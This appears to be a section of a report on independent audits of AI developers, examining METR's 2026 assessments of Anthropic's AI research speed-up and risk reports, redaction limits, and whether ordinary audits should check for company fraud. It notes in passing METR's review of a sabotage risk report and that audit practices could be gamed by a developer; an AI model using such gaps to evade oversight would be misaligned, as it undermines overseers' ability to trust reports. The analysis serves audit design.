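The work behind METR's September 2026 summary of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research was close to AAL-1 (METR, 2026). METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

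METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went much deeper. About two and a half full-time-equivalent staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Anthropic also provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

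METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

METR tested the conclusion by analysing the benchmark scores in several ways. Its main analysis gave a rate 1.9 times the old one. Other assumptions gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including other developers' models gave 1.4 times. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

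These are good checks on the analysis but weaker checks on the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR therefore could not rerun the tests on those models to confirm the scores. Nothing suggests that the scores were false, but on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, figures from a company's own systems would normally get an evidence grade of 1 at most. The assessment included the interviews and compute data of an AAL-2 audit, but not the repeated tests.

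Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published assessment. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa quotes METR as acknowledging that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

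Readers of the public version can tell that evidence is missing, and roughly what kind, but they can't check METR's reasoning. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should ask for it.

METR also checked Anthropic's risk report from August. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

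METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report more sharply. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions.

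METR has therefore been willing to contradict a company whose cooperation it needs. The August finding also shows that an audit can check a company's public wording without assuming fraud. But METR could compare the public wording with the private version only because Anthropic supplied both, and a company that wanted to deceive METR could have edited the private version too.

### Whether ordinary audits should look for fraud

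One view is that auditors should assume good faith in ordinary audits and state that assumption. An AAL-1 audit costs a fraction of an AAL-3 one, and few people have the expertise to do either. Deeper access also creates more opportunities for model weights and trade secrets to leak. If most failures are careless rather than deliberate, cheaper audits of many systems may prevent more harm than a search for fraud at one company. Auditors who assume good faith also avoid promising AAL-4 assurance, which is not yet feasible.

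An auditor who shows distrust of a company could also lose its cooperation. METR said that it depended on good working relationships in its pilot with four AI companies, and that this was partly why it had offered them a "silent exit option". If this option let a company leave without publicity, it made joining easier, but readers could not tell whether any company had left.

The case against excluding fraud from an audit is that a dishonest company would willingly buy an audit that can't expose it. Suppose five in 100 companies are hiding something serious. If the audit can't detect deception, all 100 may pass, and 5% of those that pass will be deceivers. If it catches four of the five and never accuses an honest company, about 1% of those that pass will be deceivers. Honest companies also gain from an audit that can detect deception, because passing it is some evidence of honesty.

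Readers may also overlook the exclusion. Wirecard's investors saw an auditor's approval and had little reason to ask how the bank documents had reached EY. Financial auditors can't exclude fraud, because international standards require them to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement from fraud or error.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an audit that relied on the developer's good faith. METR acknowledged afterwards that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them. This admission is useful to readers, but it could also help a developer with something to hide.

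For the largest AI companies, cost is a weak reason to leave fraud out of an audit's scope. Suppose a deeper audit costs an extra $3 million a year, the chance that the company is hiding something serious is 2%, and the audit would find it 80% of the time. The deeper audit then pays for itself if each discovery prevents at least $190 million in harm. A discovery could easily prevent that much harm at a company whose models could help with a major cyberattack, but is much less likely to at a small firm with a procurement agent. This calculation leaves out the risk of leaks, which may be a better argument against deep access.

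The choice is also less stark than the levels make it seem, because some checks for fraud take little effort. An auditor can repeat a few of the company's tests, write directly to its cloud provider, and choose samples without notice. Repeating a test can expose an invented score even if the auditor doesn't suspect fraud. These checks belong in ordinary audits, while the search for hidden training runs and compromised hardware can be left to the higher levels.

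Any audit report should state the limits of its checks beside the conclusion they affect. For the procurement agent, one sentence would be enough: "We relied on the provider's logs and could not have detected a warning that someone deleted."
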